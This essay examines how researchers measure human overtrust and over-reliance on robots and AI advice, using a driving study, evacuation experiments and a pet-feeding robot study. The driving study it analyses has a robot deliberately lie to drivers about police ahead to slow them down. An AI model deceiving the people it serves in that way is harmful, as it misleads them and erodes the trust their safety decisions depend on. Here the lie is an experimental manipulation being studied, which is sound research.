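If drivers' trust ratings fell after the lie but they obeyed the next warning as often as before, there would be at least three explanations. The chance of police might still be high enough to justify slowing down, drivers might be obeying for reasons other than trust, or the questionnaire might be measuring something other than what drivers expect of the robot. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for instance, people's trust ratings correlated strongly with how usable they found the system. A deceived driver might similarly give a low rating out of annoyance but still believe the next report of police.

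Researchers could separate belief from annoyance by having drivers bet a little money, just after the warning, on whether police are ahead. People have less reason to express their feelings about the robot in a bet, because doing so would lose them money. The researchers could also change how much time drivers lose by obeying. If driving slowly added eight minutes instead of four, the chance of police above which obeying is worthwhile would rise from 27% to 53%. Drivers who had never caught the robot lying and put the chance at 67% should still obey, while deceived drivers who put it at 33% should speed.

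The table uses the same invented figures to show what each explanation predicts for the deceived drivers, assuming they obey the warning when doing so delays them by four minutes.

| Explanation | Their bets imply a chance of police of | If obeying costs eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 33% | They speed |
| Motive other than trust | Possibly below 27% | Many still obey |
| Poor questionnaire | About 67%, as before the lie | They obey |

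Identifying a motive other than trust would require further tests. If people obey because they think the researchers expect it, fewer should obey after reading that they may drive however they like and that their pay won't change. If they obey out of habit, they should also drive slowly when the robot says nothing. An open question about their reasons, like the one Weerawardhana and colleagues asked, could reveal motives the researchers hadn't thought of. It should come after the drive so that it doesn't make people reconsider how fast to go.

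Researchers would also need to compare each driver's bet with that driver's own speed. Suppose the average bet implies a 33% chance of police, and half the drivers obey. All the drivers might put the chance at 33% but choose differently because they disagree about how long a police stop would take. Or half might put the chance at 60% and obey, while the other half put it at 6% and speed. In the second case, the drivers who obeyed still mostly believed the robot, and the group's average trust would be low because of the drivers who had stopped following its advice.

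## When following the robot counts as over-reliance

According to Georgia Tech's news release, the drivers' compliance shows that they trusted the robot too much. Compliance alone can't establish this. The argument from compliance to over-reliance needs four premises:

1. People did what the robot advised.
2. They did it because the robot advised it.
3. They had grounds to know that the robot was unreliable.
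4. Their own judgement would have served them better.

Following a robot counts as over-reliance only if people have reason to doubt it and a better basis for deciding. Poor advice can still be better than guessing. For example, a tourist whose map is wrong one time in five will usually reach the station sooner by using it than by picking streets at random.

### Overtrust, over-reliance and hindsight

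Researchers disagree about when trust in a robot becomes overtrust. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where 25 people from law, philosophy, engineering and other fields found it hard to state necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. The participants agreed that it involves expecting a robot to perform better than it can. The paper also quotes an earlier definition, which says that people overtrust a robot if they underestimate how likely it is to let them down, how much they would lose if it did, or both.

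Those definitions concern what people believe. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance by what people do, such as accepting a wrong answer from a language model or handing it a decision they should have kept. Its example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security flaw despite having the expertise to act differently. By this definition, a driver who is certain the robot is right about the police but speeds anyway may overtrust the robot without over-relying on it.

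Researchers disagree more deeply about whether to judge reliance in hindsight. Many call reliance appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. It also implies that a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but had an unlucky outcome chose badly. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the machine whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the machine, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

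Whether drivers in the driving study over-relied on the robot depends on which of the two standards we use. If we judge by outcome, every driver who believed the false report over-relied. If we judge by strategy, it depends on how reliable the drivers could have expected the robot to be.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Most experiments on AI advice still judge reliance by outcome, though in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.

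Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out a flaw in this method. Someone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the machine may have been misled, or may have had that answer all along. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record a decision before the advice and another after it. They can then calculate two scores:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, divided by the number of times they were wrong and the advice was correct.
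- Relative self-reliance is the number of times people kept a correct answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times they were right and the advice was wrong.

Ten of the 22 studies used this approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. The remaining two took a dominance view, in which researchers ask whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. The table applies the three views to a driver who guesses whether police are ahead, hears the robot's report and then decides what to believe.

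| What happens | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road clear; driver expects no police, then believes a false report | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Road clear; driver already expects police, and a false report confirms it | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Police ahead; driver expects none and rejects a true report | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
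| Police ahead; driver expects none, then believes a true report | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

Under the dominance view, the driver in the last row shows a kind of "over-reliance" even though they are right to believe the robot. Rates of over-reliance from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice should be counted separately because a change that prevents one mistake can cause the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw only which features the AI had used. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the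 opposite trade-off among 126 people classifying images. Explanations shown with confidence scores helped them resist wrong advice but made them less willing to accept correct advice.

Appropriate reliance can improve overall without a clear change in how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall. But people overrode wrong advice in about 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who saw only the overall score might think explanations had made people better at spotting errors.

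Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how reliable each source is, and chooses whatever gives the best result on average. A person over-relies if their level is higher than the ideal and under-relies if it is lower, regardless of how each piece of advice turns out.

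People can also follow advice as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Suppose six of ten warnings are true, and an attentive driver could tell which. A driver who obeys four true warnings and two false ones relies on the warnings the right amount, but still loses time or gets stopped. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and calculate it separately from the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely. They measure both losses by how much worse off people end up, so a mistake that has almost no consequences barely counts.

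Under this definition, an ideal driver with the same aims would follow either all of the robot's police warnings or none, because the drivers couldn't tell true warnings from false ones. By the earlier arithmetic, ignoring the robot was a mistake if two thirds of its warnings were true, and obeying it was a mistake if it said "police" on every trip, but the drivers couldn't know which was the case.

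### The drive, premise by premise

The study gives reasonable evidence that some drivers relied on the robot, at least online, where its warning seems to have slowed about a fifth of those who would otherwise have sped.

The argument fails because the drivers had no grounds to know the robot had lied until they arrived. They were in much the same position as someone who slows down when a hire car's navigation system reports a speed camera. Few people would call that over-reliance, even if the camera had been removed the week before.

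Rogers and colleagues could reply that the drivers had no evidence that the robot was reliable either. Some of those who obeyed in person said the robot knew more about the situation than they did, but it had not shown them that it knew anything. With a friend's life at stake, perhaps they should have wanted to know where the report came from before giving up several minutes. This is the best argument for the researchers' reading, and it shows that people can credit a robot with knowledge on very little evidence.

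But a lack of proof that the robot is reliable is not evidence that it is unreliable. People reasonably assume that a device built into a car does roughly what it appears to do, because manufacturers seldom install warnings meant to mislead. The high stakes don't clearly favour ignoring the robot either, since a police stop would also have delayed the friend's treatment.

Two changes to the experiment could support the claim of excessive trust. Researchers could tell some drivers that the robot's police reports had been right on 95% of past trips, others 50%, and others 5%. If about as many drivers obeyed in each group, at least some would be relying on the robot more than its record justified. Researchers could also have the robot report police on a long, straight road that was visibly empty. Drivers who slowed down because of the report would be relying on it despite seeing good evidence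 against it.

It is also debatable whether the drivers' own judgement would have served them better. Most people who drove without a robot sped, which on an empty road would have got the friend to hospital sooner. Since delay could be fatal in the story, this is a strong reason to say the robot's advice made things worse.

On the other hand, keeping to the limit is lawful, and a car at 20 mph is less dangerous to everyone else on the road. Pedestrians have not agreed to take a risk for the driver's friend, and a crash could kill the friend too. Someone who thinks drivers should keep to the limit even in an emergency would say that the robot's lie led people to do the right thing for a false reason, when their own judgement would have led them to act worse.

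The right answer depends partly on whose interests count. If only the friend's survival matters, speeding on that road was probably better. If the safety of strangers matters too, the answer depends on how much the minutes saved would help the friend and how much speeding would endanger others. A driver could not easily judge either. So even if the drivers had known that the robot was unreliable, showing that they relied on it too much would still require an ethical argument about speeding in an emergency.

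### After a discovered lie, and in a fire

A driver who has caught the robot lying has a reason to doubt it that they lacked on the first drive. But obeying its next police warning doesn't by itself show over-reliance. The driver may be obeying out of habit, or because a doubtful warning can still be worth obeying, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

The case for calling this over-reliance is much stronger if the driver could easily have checked the robot's claim. Suppose a reliable traffic app is open on the dashboard and shows no police, but the driver doesn't glance at it before slowing down for a robot that lied an hour ago. Checking would have taken only a moment, and the driver's own judgement, informed by the app, would have served them better than the robot's word.

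The staged fire is harder to classify. Every volunteer followed the robot, including the half who had some grounds for doubt because it had just guided them badly. Aroyo and colleagues cite the staged fire as an example of overtrust because people followed the robot rather than the emergency signs.

A defender of the volunteers could say that people can reasonably presume an emergency guide robot has the correct escape routes, because whoever put it in the building had every reason to provide them. Finding a meeting room is a different task. A new receptionist might send a visitor to the wrong office and still know where the fire doors are.

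That presumption is reasonable, but bad guidance should weaken it. A robot that gets lost in a corridor may be wrong about its location, and then even a perfect list of exits won't help. The volunteers could also have left the way they came in. It is less clear that this would have been better, since the robot did direct them to an exit, and someone in a smoky corridor might sensibly prefer a closer one.

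The presumption no longer applies when the robot points to a dark room with no visible way out, as it did in a later trial. Participants who headed towards the room could see that it was a bad choice. They came closer to over-reliance than anyone else in the evacuation experiments, unless they thought the researchers wanted them to go there.

The same uncertainty affects Salem and colleagues' experiment with a faulty robot. Aroyo and colleagues report that some of the robot's odd requests involved damaging property or revealing information, and that its faults lowered participants' opinion of its reliability but not their willingness to comply. The participants had reason to doubt the robot, and their own judgement would probably have been to refuse.

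### The robot that fed the cat

A study of a pet-feeding robot comes nearer to meeting all four premises. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat at home with the robot. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with pleasant pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. If it hadn't, they could phone relatives for help.

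Before they left, participants watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and they read customer reviews that were either enthusiastic or disappointed. The robot then worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week, it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant chose the jungle on those days.

| | Trust rating, from 0 to 10 | Average number of checks that week |
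|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, when the robot failed | 3.4 | 2.6 |

As the robot kept working, trust rose and people checked less. By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58%) had died.

The fourth week's trust ratings and checks cover different times, which may explain why trust appeared to collapse while behaviour barely changed. Participants rated their trust at the end of the week, when they knew what had happened. The checks include days before the robot failed and, for many participants, days after the cat had died, when checking was pointless.

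The participants who lost their cats did rely on the robot, since they left the cats in its care without checking whether the animals had eaten. Checking was a better option and required no expertise. The robot failed three days running, so anyone who checked every third day would apparently have found out in time. That is 2.3 checks a week, the same as the average in the third week. If everybody had checked on a random third of days, only about 30% of the cats would have died. The actual figure was much higher, which suggests that some people checked often and many hardly at all.

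It is less certain whether participants had grounds to know that the robot was unreliable. About three quarters of them had seen a bad demonstration, bad reviews or both. Trust was initially much lower after the bad demonstration, averaging 3.5 compared with 6.5 after the good one, but a week later the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews had a statistically significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. However, 52% of the cats died after a bad demonstration and 64% after a good one, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that large.

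Ullrich and colleagues raise the main objection to their own test, which is that it might seem "unfair" because anybody would trust a machine that had worked so many times. They answer that real technology often fails in this way. Most people who take their hands off the wheel of a partly automated car come to no harm, so they learn little about the danger from experience.

The objection is strong for the quarter or so of participants who saw only good signs, but weaker for the rest. Participants also seem to have seen the feeding results only when they checked, so the average participant had seen only about eight successful feedings by the end of the three perfect weeks. Even a robot that fails on three days in ten has about a 6% chance of passing eight random checks in a row. Eight successes were not much of a reason to stop checking when a cat's life was at stake and checking took only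 a dull drive.

But people might check more often on a real cat than on this imaginary one. Among participants who owned a pet, 51% of the cats died, compared with 63% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may also have skipped the checks because the jungle was more fun, whatever they thought of the robot. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and use the word "overtrust" for any use of a machine beyond what it can reliably do, whether the cause is trust, habit or wishful thinking.

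The robot also never lied or gave advice. For the second drive, the study suggests one way over-reliance could develop after a clear warning. A driver who catches the assistant lying once and then gets a month of accurate reports might stop checking, as the cat owners did. Accurate traffic reports on ordinary days would be weak evidence of what the assistant will say in the next emergency.

### When the next warning is true

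Drivers who have been deceived can also make the opposite mistake and reject true advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system, sometimes because of its past errors. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of 249 people, found that those who overrated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. Neither finding concerns lies, but a lie gives people another reason to prefer their own judgement.

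Suppose a driver has learned that the robot lied about police on the way to the hospital. On another urgent trip, it reports police again, and this time they are there. As in the earlier example, driving slowly adds four minutes and a police stop takes 15. After the lie, the driver puts the chance of police at 20%, and so expects to lose three minutes on average by speeding and four by obeying. The driver speeds, and an officer stops the car.

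Given what the driver knew, speeding was the quicker choice on average, but the advice was true and rejecting it lost the driver 15 minutes. Judged by outcome alone, this is under-reliance. Drivers who believe the false report on the first drive and drivers who reject the true one on the second can both be making a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

Suppose instead that the robot warns of ice around the next bend. Slowing down adds one minute to the trip. If there is ice, a driver who doesn't slow down has a one in ten chance of leaving the road, and would accept a ten-hour delay to avoid doing so. Ignoring a true warning is therefore as bad, on average, as a 60-minute delay.

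| Warning | Chance that it is true | Average cost of ignoring it | Cost of obeying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 20% | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ice | 20% | 12 minutes | 1 minute |

The driver doubts both warnings equally but should obey only the one about ice. Ignoring that warning would be under-reliance even if the road turned out to be dry. Slowing down is the better choice unless the chance of ice is below one in 60.

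A driver who thinks the robot lied about police to slow them down may suspect that it is lying about the ice too, which might lower their estimate of the chance of ice from 20% to 5%. At 5%, ignoring the warning would still lose the driver three minutes on average, while slowing down would add one minute. Ignoring the warning would make sense only if the lie had destroyed almost all of the driver's belief in it.

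That much doubt is sometimes justified. If the robot warns of ice on every trip, the driver should ignore it on a warm July evening. On a freezing night, the chance of ice may be well above 1.7% whatever the robot says, but a careful driver would slow down for the bend anyway. The driver could often tell these situations apart by checking the outside temperature.

Ullrich and colleagues think people often don't distinguish between situations in this way. They think the same habit of generalising leads people both to trust a machine with tasks it can't do and to dismiss it after one failure. In the feeding experiment, trust ended lower than it had started, and it fell furthest among people who had read good reviews. Their final trust ratings averaged 3.0, compared with 3.9 among those who had read bad reviews. If drivers react to a lie in the same way, an assistant with an excellent reputation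 could lose the most trust, including trust in its most important warnings.

Explanations may prevent some of this under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicted that explaining a recommendation when someone's trust is low would make them less likely to reject good advice, without an equal rise in their acceptance of bad advice. The robot could tell the driver, for example, that the road sensor reads minus two degrees. This would help most if the driver could check the reading, since a robot that has lied about police could also lie about the temperature.

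To see whether drivers under-rely on a robot after a lie, an experiment must include true warnings. Every warning in the 2023 drive was false, so a person who ignored everything the robot said would have seemed to have perfect judgement. Suppose that, on a second drive, 60% of drivers who had never caught the robot lying obeyed both its false warnings and its true warnings about ice, compared with 20% of those who had. The results for false warnings alone would show a great improvement, even though the lie had not made drivers any better at telling true warnings from false ones and twice as many would take an icy bend at full speed.
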